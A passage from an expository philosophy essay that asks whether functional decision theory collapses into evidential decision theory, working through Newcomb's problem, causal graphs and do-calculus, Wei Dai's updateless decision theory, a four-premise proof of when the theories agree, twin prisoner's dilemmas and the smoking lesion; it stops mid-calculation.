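# Does Functional Decision Theory Collapse into Evidential Decision Theory?

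## What the two theories say and what "collapse" could mean

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choice will lead to. In most decision theories, she should pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act, so an act scores well when it is a sign of good outcomes. In causal decision theory (CDT), an act scores well when it promotes good outcomes, because the probabilities measure what the act would bring about.

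In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT). On this theory, an agent should think of her way of deciding as a fixed mathematical function and ask which output of that function would lead to the best result. They presented FDT as related to CDT, but some readers, both critics and sympathisers, have concluded that it is EDT with the output of an algorithm in place of the bodily act.

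### Newcomb's problem

The three theories usually meet in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb formulated and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast her choice, put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing, and left the box empty if it was two-boxing. The predictor's forecasts have been right 99% of the time, and the agent knows all of this. The payoffs, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, are:

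| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) states conditions that most writers take for granted. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. The agent has plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, so her thinking cannot affect their contents. Neal notes that fifty-seven years of argument about what she should do have produced no consensus.

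An evidential theorist takes one box because it would be excellent news to learn that she had done so. People who take one box nearly always find the million, while those who take both nearly always find the opaque box empty.

A causal theorist takes both boxes, because the predictor has already acted and the second box adds $1,000 whether or not the million is there. She expects to leave with only $1,000, and she knows that one-boxers leave rich. Her usual reply is that one-boxing is still irrational, even though the problem rewards it.

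A functional theorist takes one box, like the evidential theorist, but for a different reason. The predictor forecast her choice by modelling how she decides, so when she imagines her reasoning reaching an answer, she imagines the predictor's model reaching the same one. She therefore imagines an empty box if her answer is "take both" and a full box if it is "take one". She thinks it is a mistake to imagine her decision procedure giving a different answer while a competent forecast of that answer stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that she does not believe in signals to the past.

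### Learning a fact and making it true

The dispute between evidential and causal decision theorists rests on the difference between learning that something is true and making it true. In a familiar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, the mercury in a barometer falls when air pressure drops, and a storm arrives shortly afterwards. Someone who sees the mercury fall should expect a storm, but forcing it down by hand should not change her forecast.

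In symbols, the conditional probability P(storm | mercury low) is high, while the interventional probability P(storm | do(mercury low)) is just the ordinary chance of a storm. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An intervention sets a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the mechanisms behind every other variable alone (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*, 2018). Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, distinguishes the average result among people who in fact choose an option from the average result if some outside force made everybody choose it. He defines EDT by the observed average and CDT by the enforced one, each as the agent herself estimates it.

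The difference is easy to see in a graph with a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly influences. In the barometer case, one arrow runs from pressure to mercury and another from pressure to storm. No arrow leaves the mercury, but a route still connects it to the storm, going backwards along the arrow from pressure to mercury and then forwards along the arrow from pressure to storm. A route like this, which leaves a variable through its own causes, is called a back-door path, and it carries information but not influence.

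Forcing the mercury down removes the arrow pointing into it, which eliminates the back-door path. Reading the pressure from a second instrument also blocks the path, because the mercury level then gives no further information. When every back-door path is absent or blocked in this way, observing a variable and setting it lead to the same predictions.

Causal theorists give Newcomb's problem the same causal structure as the barometer case. The agent's predisposition takes the place of the pressure and causes both her act and the forecast, and the forecast determines the contents of the box. Setting the act by intervention cuts its link to the predisposition, so the box is as likely to be full as it was before. The evidential agent leaves the link in place. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, describe her as one-boxing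 because of a back-door path, in which her act is evidence about her decision rule, the rule is evidence about the forecast, and the forecast determines how much money is in the box.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with causal decision theorists that a rational choice depends on what would happen if the agent made it, not on what it would suggest about the circumstances behind it. Suppose an agent can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Someone who learned that she had picked up the $1 would guess that she had a good reason, perhaps that a stranger nearby was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she were to take the $1 instead of the $100, she would simply end up with less money.

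### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with CDT about which things depend on a choice. If two reliable calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048, neither influences the other. But someone who reads 7336 on one can be confident that the other shows the same number, because both displays depend on the same arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems that compute the same function depend subjunctively on that function.

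They distinguish the new relation from coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and a calculator in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still be pink if the buyer in Paris had chosen green. Ordinary causation, however, is a special case of the relation. For example, a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different.

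The agent and her predictor resemble the two calculators. The predictor's model and the agent's mind compute the same function, and errors in the model weaken the connection without eliminating it. A functional theorist therefore adds a node, F, to the graph to represent the output of the agent's decision algorithm on its present input. Arrows run from F to the act and from F to the forecast, and she intervenes on F. The act and the contents of the box are both downstream of F, so they change together in her hypotheticals. A causal theorist using the same graph would intervene on the act, which would leave the forecast unchanged.

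FDT requires reasoning about logical impossibilities. An algorithm that returns "one box" on a given input does so by logical necessity, so imagining it returning "two boxes" is like imagining 6288 + 1048 coming to some other number. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Their working version of the theory takes the graph as given, and they leave open how to discover which arrows belong in it. Much of the case for collapse starts from this gap, since an evidential theorist can fill it by dropping the arrows and using the probabilities.

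### Three claims under one slogan

Yudkowsky and Soares sum up each theory as a question. A causal agent asks which physical act causes the best outcome. An evidential agent asks which physical act would be the best news. A functional agent asks which output of her decision procedure causes the best outcome. The remaining combination is to ask which output would be the best news.

| | What would it bring about? | What news would it be? |
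|---|---|---|
| The agent's physical act | CDT | Act-EDT |
| The output of her algorithm | FDT | Output-EDT |

Act-EDT is the standard evidential theory. The agent updates on what she has observed, then picks the act with the highest expected utility given that she performs it. Under Output-EDT, she instead supposes that her algorithm returns a certain answer to the input she has received, and asks how well things go if it does. She does not also update on the input. People who suspect a collapse think FDT and Output-EDT are the same theory, but they may mean any of three claims by this.

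One meaning of "collapse" is that the two theories give the same verdict in every decision problem. A single clear case of disagreement would refute this, and candidates are easy to describe. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem bases its prediction on something that merely correlates with one-boxing, such as who the agent's professor was. A functional theorist should then take both boxes, while an evidential theorist who trusts the correlation still takes one. Defenders of the claim can reply that such cases turn out, on inspection, not to be genuine counterexamples. MacDermott and colleagues judge that an evidential theory of the right kind is "probably an adequate substitute for FDT", because the two seem to diverge only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined.

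Others mean that FDT uses EDT's formula but replaces the proposition "I do this" with "my algorithm outputs this". Yudkowsky and Soares gave such a formula in a footnote and called it an evidential version of FDT. They set it aside because they lacked a definition of conditional probability that works when the condition is a false logical sentence. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 blog essay, turns the footnote into an objection. It argues that if FDT's hypotheticals have no clear meaning, one can read them as ordinary degrees of belief about what else is true if the algorithm returns a given answer, but it objects that this repair "makes the theory into updateless EDT". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats a similar idea more favorably. It presents an evidential framework for agents that learn alongside one another, and claims that the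 framework captures some of FDT's core intuitions without reasoning about what would follow if an algorithm returned something it does not return.

Even if FDT and EDT share a formula, that may not show that FDT collapses into EDT. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argued that evidential and causal theorists mostly differ over whether to condition on the act itself or on an intervention that brings it about. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, defends the general thesis that the probabilities after an intervention are themselves conditional probabilities of a certain sort. If that is right, CDT also uses EDT's formula with a different proposition in it, yet almost nobody concludes that CDT is evidential. So anyone who argues for the collapse from the shared formula must also show that its probabilities are ones an evidential theorist would recognise, which means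 the agent's degrees of belief with no added information about what depends on what.

The most ambitious claim is that whatever makes an option worth choosing according to FDT also makes it worth choosing according to EDT. Matching verdicts would not establish this, as an older collapse between EDT and CDT shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal models describes Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency without being able to tell. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana, which she enjoys, and likely to get a migraine, which she dreads. The banana does not cause the migraine. In the entry's example, her chance of a migraine is about 65% given that she eats a banana and about 12% given that she does not, so by simple evidential reasoning she should not eat one. Intervening on whether she eats the banana leaves the chance at 26% either way, so by causal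 reasoning she should eat it and enjoy it.

Suppose Cheryl now believes that when she deliberates she is intervening, so that the deficiency no longer influences her choice. Her causal model then has no arrow from the deficiency to eating the banana. Both conditional probabilities become 26%, and she eats the banana under EDT too. If deliberating agents always had good reason to see themselves this way, EDT and CDT would recommend the same thing in every problem, though for different reasons. Here EDT recommends eating the banana because doing so is no longer evidence of a bad outcome, while CDT recommends it because it doesn't cause one.

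*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) finds the same split between EDT and FDT in Newcomb's problem. It divides the state of the world into factors upstream of a choice and factors downstream of it. EDT uses the probability of the upstream factors given the act, while CDT uses their unconditional probability. David Lewis accused EDT of "managing the news" for this reason, since it favors acts that are good news about facts the acts cannot change. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, FDT has the same equation as CDT. The only difference is that FDT draws the line at the agent's decision procedure, which puts the prediction downstream, so she one-boxes without managing the news. The inventors of FDT also care about how a theory reaches its answer. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) say that EDT gives the right answer in one family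 of problems, but "for the wrong reason".

A defender of collapse can reply that the contrast between news and influence is clear for bananas and barometers because everyone knows what it means to intervene and change something, but nobody can intervene to change what a function returns. If "the forecast depends on my algorithm's output" means only that the output is excellent evidence about the forecast, the two justifications differ only in wording. Whether it means more than that is the hardest question in the dispute.

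### Which evidential theory?

The slogan is also unclear about which version of EDT it refers to. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, the predictor puts the million in one box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box on seeing the million there. Suppose the agent sees the million. Under Act-EDT, she updates on what she sees, so her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, and she takes both. Under FDT, she asks what her algorithm should return when she sees a full box. She reasons that if it returned "take both", she would probably be looking at an empty box, so she takes only the one with the million.

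This way of treating evidence is called "updateless" because the agent evaluates a response to an observation by the probabilities she held before making it. MacDermott and colleagues show that this feature alone accounts for the verdict. Their updateless version of EDT, a close relative of Output-EDT that conditions on the agent's whole decision rule, recommends one-boxing in this case, as FDT does. Their version of FDT that does update recommends two-boxing. They think an evidential theorist gains little merely by considering her algorithm instead of her act, because evidence about what she decides now is already evidence about what similar agents decide in similar situations, and vice versa.

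The claim that FDT is just EDT faces an immediate problem if EDT means Act-EDT, and is much more plausible if it means Output-EDT, although both are evidential in spirit. Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells each developed stricter versions of evidential theory that, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, can lead an agent to take both boxes even in the original Newcomb's problem. If EDT means one of those versions, it would disagree with FDT in the case where the two are supposed to agree.

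The formulas come first because they show exactly what must hold for FDT and an evidential theory to agree. We can then test each condition against the cases most likely to break it. In the smoking lesion, a hidden cause produces both the choice and the harm. In a blackmail problem, the outcome depends on what the agent does with evidence she already has. In some games, the players reason alike without being copies of one another. We can use such cases to test verdicts, but not to decide whether conditioning on the output of an algorithm is still evidential reasoning, or whether logical causation, the one-way dependence that FDT's arrows are meant to record, adds anything to conditional probability. Those two questions are about the formula and the justification, and we have to leave them until it is clear how far the verdicts agree.

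## Writing the formulas and proving when they agree

Under evidential, causal and functional decision theory alike, an agent should maximise expected utility, so their formulas differ only in the probability they assign to each outcome if she chooses a given option. Yudkowsky and Soares take this view from the philosopher James Joyce, who held that decision theorists agree about how to value prospects but disagree about the standpoint from which an agent should judge her options.

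### The three formulas

Let A be the agent's physical act, F the output of her decision algorithm on its present input x, and V the value of the outcome. E[V | ...] is the average of V under whatever condition follows the bar. The three theories give an option a these scores:

- Act-EDT: E[V | x, A=a]
- Output-EDT: E[V | F=a]
- FDT: E[V | do(F=a)]

The agent picks the option with the highest score.

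Act-EDT needs only the agent's probabilities. It excludes from the comparison any act that she is certain she will not perform, because conditioning on that act would mean dividing by zero.

FDT needs a graph as well as probabilities. The agent's model of the world must contain variables for the results of computations, such as one for 6288 + 1048 with most of its probability on 7336. F is another such variable, defined as the output of the agent's algorithm when it runs on the model that contains F. This definition is circular, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the circularity is harmless. An agent can have a variable for a result she has not yet worked out, and a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

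The observation x appears explicitly in the formula for act-EDT. In the other two, it enters through F, the output on input x, so a different observation gives a different variable. When a functional agent sees something new, she keeps her old probabilities and changes which variable she intervenes on.

Yudkowsky and Soares mention output-EDT in a footnote to their definition of FDT. They wanted to define the theory with an operator called "true", which takes a logical sentence and returns the agent's probabilities for the scenario in which that sentence holds. FDT would then give option a the score E[V | true(F=a)]. They did not know how to define the operator, so they used Pearl's do operator and required the graph as an extra input. In the footnote they add that "true" could be formalised in other ways, and that some functional theorists hope to condition on the logical fact itself, which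 would give "an evidential version of FDT". FDT as published and output-EDT are therefore two ways of formalising "true".

### Dai's evidential version

The evidential version is older than the paper. Wei Dai proposed what became known as updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), a post on the web forum LessWrong. He asked readers to imagine being an algorithm that knows its own source code, S, receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to return some string Y. He then asked what follows if S returns Y on input X instead of some other string.

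Any program that calls S on X, or calls a different but logically equivalent subroutine, will receive Y, so the choice of Y affects all of these programs. Dai treated the physical universe as one more program with S running somewhere inside it. Since no agent can work out everything that follows from her output, he gave the algorithm a "mathematical intuition subroutine". For each candidate output Y, this subroutine supplies a probability distribution, P_Y, over the ways the programs the agent cares about might run. The algorithm returns the Y with the highest expected utility under P_Y.

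Dai's algorithm does not update on X. Programs that never call S on X, and do not depend logically on its output there, add the same amount to every option's expected utility, so the agent can ignore them without setting their probabilities to zero. Dai illustrated this with a predictor who tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, the predictor pays her $10,000 if she would have handed over the $100 on heads. Suppose she starts with $100 and the predictor never errs. If her algorithm returns "give $100" on the input "heads", she ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If it returns "refuse", she ends with $100 either way. So she pays under Dai's theory even after seeing heads, whereas an agent who had updated on heads would keep her money.

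The 2009 notation does not show whether the theory is evidential. In P_Y the letter Y is only an index, and Dai wrote of the "consequences" of an output, as a causal theorist might. He clarified this ten years later in the comments on riceissa's *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)* (2019), where he described his original theory as "evidential-style conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution". A logically uncertain distribution assigns probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 to statements that logic already settles, such as statements about what a given program outputs.

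In the same comments, Dai explained why he needed logical uncertainty. An agent who computes her expected utility given "I make this decision" has to know what "I" refers to. Dai thought that treating "I" as primitive would cause all kinds of problems, so he replaced the sentence with "source code X outputs Y". That is a logical statement, so conditioning on it is useful only if the agent is uncertain whether it is true. How she could condition on it if it is false is a separate problem.

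The comments also record why Dai is not an author of the FDT paper. Soares wrote in an email, which his colleague Rob Bensinger posted on the forum, that Dai did not endorse FDT's focus on causal graphs and that, as he remembered it, this was one reason Dai declined to be a co-author. Dai then gave three reasons of his own. He found evidential conditioning simpler and more elegant. He knew of no compelling argument for using causal graphs to reason about logical impossibilities, although he admitted that his own approach had unsolved problems and was glad for others to explore the alternative. He had also first specified his theory in evidential terms, so he thought readers who saw his name on a paper about a causal-style theory would wonder what had changed his mind.

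Soares added that he had tried to make the paper's formalism "general enough to technically include that possibility", meaning Dai's evidential approach, but acknowledged that the paper did not emphasise it. This is good evidence that critics did not invent output-EDT to make FDT look redundant. But it does not show that output-EDT and FDT are equivalent, and Dai and Soares both thought the difference was real enough to disagree about.

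Later writers classify Dai's theory in different ways. riceissa groups its first version with FDT, believes the two give the same decisions, and asks readers for a problem on which they differ. MacDermott and colleagues accept that Dai meant his theory to be evidential, but prefer to call it logical-causal because the dependence it is meant to track seems to be the same kind as FDT's. They also note that it seems to differ from their updateless EDT on the smoking lesion. According to *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, a post that argues for the evidential formulation, both functional and updateless theories can use either logical conditional probabilities or logical interventions.

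### Four premises and a proof

The comparison between the formulas has to hold F fixed. An agent who follows output-EDT runs a different algorithm from an agent who follows FDT, so a predictor who models one of them is not modelling the other. For this reason Yudkowsky and Soares give each of their imaginary agents, an evidential Eve, a causal Carl and a functional Fiona, a model of his or her own situation. The result below concerns one model at a time, with one variable F for the output of whatever algorithm the agent in it runs. It has four premises:

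1. *Open outputs.* The agent gives every output a probability above zero.
2. *No update.* She has no observation to update on.
3. *No slips.* Her act always equals her algorithm's output.
4. *No back door.* No back-door path runs from F to V, so F and V correlate only through what lies downstream of F.

Given these premises, every option a satisfies

E[V | A=a] = E[V | F=a] = E[V | do(F=a)].

Act-EDT, output-EDT and FDT then give each option the same score and so recommend the same choice. Yudkowsky and Soares do not prove this, but the proof needs only the definition of conditional probability and a standard rule about causal graphs.

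The equality between act-EDT and output-EDT depends on the first three premises. With nothing to update on, the act-EDT score E[V | x, A=a] reduces to E[V | A=a]. With no slips, the agent does a if and only if her algorithm outputs a, except perhaps in cases with a total probability of zero. So P(A=a) = P(F=a), and P(V=v, A=a) = P(V=v, F=a) for any value v. Since every output has a positive probability, we can divide each joint probability by P(A=a) or P(F=a) respectively, which gives P(V=v | A=a) = P(V=v | F=a). Therefore E[V | A=a] = E[V | F=a].

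The equality between output-EDT and FDT depends on open outputs and the absence of a back door. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013) represents an intervention by adding a variable to the graph, with an arrow into whatever the intervention sets. For an intervention on F, this variable works like a switch. While the switch is idle, F's usual causes determine its value. Turning the switch to a sets F to a regardless of those causes. Learning that F=a while the switch is idle gives the output-EDT score, and turning the switch to a gives the FDT score.

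The scores can differ only if the position of the switch gives further evidence about V once F=a is known. Knowing F blocks the routes from the switch to V that run forwards through F. The switch's position still matters to what F=a shows about the usual causes of F, since F=a is evidence about them if the switch is idle but not if someone has turned it to a. This difference can affect V only if a cause of F has a route to V that does not pass through F. That route, together with the arrow from the cause to F, would be a back-door path. The fourth premise excludes such paths, so the two scores are equal.

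Pearl gives the same sufficient condition for any variable. Intervening on a variable gives an outcome the same probability as observing it if, once its value is known, its direct causes carry no further information about the outcome. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) restates Pearl's rule in words, saying that it holds whenever there are no back-door paths.

We can also write down how far the scores diverge when there is a back door. Let z stand for a possible state of F's direct causes. As long as every output has some chance of occurring in every such state, the scores are

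E[V | F=a] = Σ E[V | F=a, z] × P(z | F=a)

E[V | do(F=a)] = Σ E[V | F=a, z] × P(z)

where each sum runs over all the states z. The two sums differ only in their weights. An evidential agent weights each state by its probability given her output, and a functional agent by its probability before she supposes anything about her output. If V depends on z only through F, the weights make no difference and the sums are equal. The same pair of sums, applied to the act of eating, produces Cheryl's two different migraine forecasts in the banana case.

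The proof shows that different versions of the collapse depend on different premises. Output-EDT and FDT agree as long as every output is open and there is no back door. This holds even if the agent has made observations or sometimes fails to do what her algorithm outputs, because neither formula updates on x or mentions A. Such observations and failures can still cause problems for act-EDT.

The transparent Newcomb problem illustrates this. Suppose the agent sees the million and would certainly take both boxes if she saw that the box was empty. Act-EDT assigns $1,000,000 to taking one box and $1,001,000 to taking both, because she has already updated on the full box. For output-EDT and FDT, F is what her algorithm returns when she sees a full box. If it returns "one box", she averages $990,010, because 99% of the time the box is full and she takes the million, and 1% of the time it is empty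 and she takes $1,000. If it returns "both", she averages $11,000.

A similar separation appears in *operationalizing fdt*, a 2026 post on the AI Alignment Forum. In its example, a driver will rescue a hitchhiker stranded in the desert only if the driver foresees that she will pay once they reach town. She is now in town, and that fact is downstream of what her algorithm does there. In ordinary causal reasoning, an agent cannot observe what is downstream of her present act, because it lies in the future. In a graph with logical variables she can, so the post splits a logical intervention into two operations. One makes the agent forget observations that are downstream of her choice, and the other cuts the arrows leading into her choice. Ordinary EDT does neither. An agent who only cuts the arrows refuses to pay, because she still takes her rescue as given. An agent who forgets pays whether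 or not she also cuts the arrows. The post calls forgetting without cutting a variant of EDT, and its author is unsure whether to prefer it to doing both. Forgetting therefore changes the verdict in the hitchhiker's case, as it does in the transparent Newcomb problem, while cutting makes a difference only if there is a back-door path to close.

MacDermott and colleagues note that an evidential agent could in principle estimate her formula by watching similar agents face the same problem and recording what they observed, what they decided and how they fared. FDT's main open problem is that nobody can yet say how to discover what would happen under an intervention on a logical variable. If the premises hold, output-EDT gives FDT's answer without solving that problem. One does need the graph to know whether there is a back door, as a functional theorist may point out. But an evidential agent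 does not need to know this, because she uses her formula whether or not it gives FDT's answer.

### The premises are sufficient but not necessary

The three theories can agree even when some of the premises fail. If an agent observes that the boxes are on a green table, updating on this changes no score. An agent who is certain she will take one box gives two-boxing a probability of zero, so she cannot condition on it. As Yudkowsky and Soares observe, she then takes one box under EDT because it is the only option left to consider, and FDT also recommends one box.

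The theories' verdicts can also agree even when their scores differ. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent's hand slips 1% of the time and takes the option her algorithm did not choose. The predictor forecasts the algorithm's output with 99% accuracy but does not forecast slips. Before deliberating, the agent thinks the two outputs equally likely. FDT and output-EDT then give $990,010 for one-boxing and $10,990 for two-boxing. Under act-EDT the agent must allow that her act might have been a slip, so the scores are $980,200 and $20,800. The first equality in the proof fails, but all three theories still recommend one box by a wide margin. A back-door path might also change the scores too little to reverse their order, or the effects of several such paths might cancel out.

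A problem therefore refutes the claim that the verdicts always match only if it violates a premise badly enough to change which option ranks highest.

It also does not matter whether the agent chooses a single output or a policy, a rule that gives an act for every possible observation. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the policy version but use single outputs because the difference does not affect the problems in their paper. The proof works for policies if F is the agent's policy and she always acts as it directs. Policies can matter in coordination problems. In one of Dai's, cited by riceissa, two copies of an agent both answer "A" if they choose single outputs, but one answers "A" and the other "B" if they choose policies. But both the evidential and the interventional formula have a policy version, so this case does not bear on whether FDT collapses.

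### The condition in the paper

Yudkowsky and Soares state a condition of their own, under which EDT, CDT and FDT all agree. The agent's act must correlate with other variables only because it causes them, with the possible exception of its correlation with F. They conclude that

E[V | A=a] = E[V | do(A=a)] = E[V | do(F=a)].

An ordinary choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill can satisfy this condition, as long as no hidden factor influences both which bill the agent picks up and what it is worth to her. Strictly, the last equality also requires the act to match the output, an assumption left unstated. If the act sometimes differed from the output, setting F would give a mixture of the results of her possible acts.

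The condition is much narrower than the four premises, because it must also make CDT agree with FDT and EDT. It fails whenever somebody forecasts the agent's behaviour, since her act then correlates with a forecast it does not cause. Yudkowsky and Soares use such problems to distinguish the three theories. But when the condition fails, it follows only that at least one theory may disagree with the others, and the four premises show that FDT and EDT can still agree.

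In the graph of Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent relies on a back-door path that runs backwards from the act A to F, then forwards to the box. A causal theorist intervenes on A, which cuts this path. A functional theorist intervenes on F instead, so only the forward part of the path is needed.

### Newcomb's problem on all three formulas

Newcomb's problem satisfies the four premises under the usual assumptions. The agent has not settled what she will do, she cannot see what is in the opaque box, her act matches her output, and no variable in the graph influences her output and also influences the money by a separate route.

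Under act-EDT, the agent calculates her average payoff for each choice. If she takes one box, there is a 99% chance that the forecast was right and she gets $1,000,000, and a 1% chance that she gets nothing, so her average is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both boxes, there is a 1% chance that the forecast was wrong and she gets $1,001,000, and a 99% chance that she gets $1,000, so her average is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

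Under output-EDT, she considers the cases in which her algorithm outputs "one box" and those in which it outputs "both". Because she never slips, these are exactly the cases in which she takes one box and those in which she takes both, so the sums do not change.

Under FDT, she sets F to "one box" and follows the arrows. Her act becomes one-boxing, and the forecast is one-boxing with probability 0.99, so her average payoff is again $990,000. Setting F to "both" gives $11,000.

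| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Act-EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Output-EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

In the last row, p is the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Under CDT, p is the same whichever act she chooses, so taking both boxes always scores $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box.

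Yudkowsky and Soares give Eve's score for one-boxing as $999,000 and Fiona's as $990,000. The difference is an arithmetic slip, not a disagreement between EDT and FDT. They derive Eve's figure from a 0.99 probability that the box is full, and 0.99 times $1,000,000 is $990,000.

The three formulas agree however accurate the predictor is, as long as the forecast still depends on F. If the forecast is right with probability q, whichever output the agent's algorithm gives, all three formulas value one-boxing at q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000. They all switch from two-boxing to one-boxing when q passes 50.05%.

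### Exact twins in a prisoner's dilemma

The same agreement holds in a game between two people who reason in exactly the same way. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Neither choice causes the other. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this game has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the forecast.

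Suppose that the twins run the same algorithm on the same input and that neither ever slips. A single variable F then determines both acts. Given the agent's act, her twin certainly does the same, so act-EDT gives cooperation a score of $1,000,000 and defection a score of $1,000. Her algorithm outputs "cooperate" in exactly the cases in which she cooperates, so output-EDT gives the same two scores. FDT does too, because setting F to either output makes both twins act on it. All three theories therefore recommend cooperation. A causal theorist defects, because she treats her twin's act as fixed, and defecting adds $1,000 whatever that act is.

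FDT reaches this answer only with a particular graph. MacDermott and colleagues point out that when an agent's opponent has the same source code, there are two ways to understand an intervention on her policy. It might change only the physical result of compiling the code in her own machine, or it might change how the code compiles everywhere. On the physical reading, the shared source code is a common cause of two separate policies, so a back-door path runs from her policy to her opponent's act. The intervention cuts that path, and she defects even if she is choosing a whole policy. On the logical reading, both acts are downstream of the variable she sets, so she cooperates.

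An evidential agent cooperates under either graph, because the probabilities are the same in both. So for exact twins, the no-back-door premise holds because the functional theorist has drawn a single logical variable upstream of both players. This is a natural way to describe two machines computing one function, but the right graph is much less clear if the players run slightly different algorithms whose outputs nearly always match.

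### Which premise each test attacks

In the smoking lesion, a hidden condition makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. If the lesion affects the output of the agent's algorithm, it opens a back-door path and could separate output-EDT from FDT. But F is supposed to be a mathematical fact, and no lesion can change what a given function returns on a given input. If the lesion instead affects which algorithm the agent runs, her act no longer always equals the output of one fixed algorithm, so the no-slips premise fails. The cosmic ray problem, in which radiation occasionally reverses what an agent was going to do, violates the no-slips premise directly and could separate only act-EDT from FDT.

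Blackmail problems challenge the no-update premise. The agent receives a letter whose arrival depends partly on how she would respond to it. Under act-EDT, she updates on having received it. Under output-EDT and FDT she does not, so these two theories should agree about the letter unless there is also a back door. Games between similar but not identical reasoners challenge the no-back-door premise. F and the other player's output are evidence about each other, but there may be no arrow from F to the other player's choice.

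The open-outputs premise matters when an agent can work out what her own algorithm returns. She must then give every other output a probability of zero, which leaves the output-EDT formula undefined for the options she will not choose. FDT can still score those options, but only if the graph specifies what would follow from a false statement of logic.

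## Testing common-cause cases: the smoking lesion and the cosmic ray

Newcomb's problem cannot separate FDT from the evidential theories, because they all recommend taking one box. Philosophers have long treated the smoking lesion, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980, as a case that can. In this problem, smoking does not cause lung cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking, and 99% of those who have it develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

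Under CDT she smokes, because smoking cannot give her the lesion. Under act-EDT she refrains, because smoking would be a sign that she has it. Yudkowsky and Soares, following the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, point out that this problem can have exactly the same probabilities as Newcomb's problem, with the variables renamed. The lesion replaces the disposition to take two boxes, death replaces the empty box, and smoking replaces two-boxing. Under act-EDT, refraining then has an expected value of $990,000 and smoking $11,000. An evidential agent relies only on the probabilities, so she cannot treat the two problems differently. Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent must either two-box and smoke or one-box and refrain.

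Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she can one-box and smoke. They imagine offering a causal agent two binding commitments, one to take one box, which takes effect before the predictor makes the forecast, and one not to smoke, which takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would accept the first because it makes her much more likely to get the million, but decline the second because it does nothing for her health. So the problems differ in a way that matters to the decision. Yudkowsky and Soares think the difference is that a predictor reasons about what the agent will do, while a lesion does not. According to *Smoking Lesion*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, the functional theorist smokes because her decision procedure does not influence whether she gets cancer, and she prefers to smoke whether or not she gets it.

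The abstract of the FDT paper lists the smoking lesion among the theory's advantages over EDT, but the advantage is over act-EDT. Output-EDT conditions on what a function returns, and the story doesn't include the probability of cancer given that output. We need a more detailed model to work it out.

### Two decision functions

In Yudkowsky and Soares's formalisation, the lesion determines which decision function the agent runs. If the lesion makes people love smoking, it changes their preferences, and agents with different preferences run different decision functions. Let F_S be the function of an agent who values smoking at $1,000, and F_R the function of an agent who values it at −$1. If the agent has the lesion, she does whatever F_S returns, and if she does not, she does whatever F_R returns. She does not know which function is hers.

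Suppose she does have the lesion, so FDT tells her to intervene on F_S. Let p be her probability that she has the lesion, and q her probability that F_R returns "smoke". A person with the lesion has a 1% chance of escaping cancer, which is worth $10,000 on average, and a person without it has a 99% chance, which is worth $990,000. Her two scores are

- Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)
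- Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

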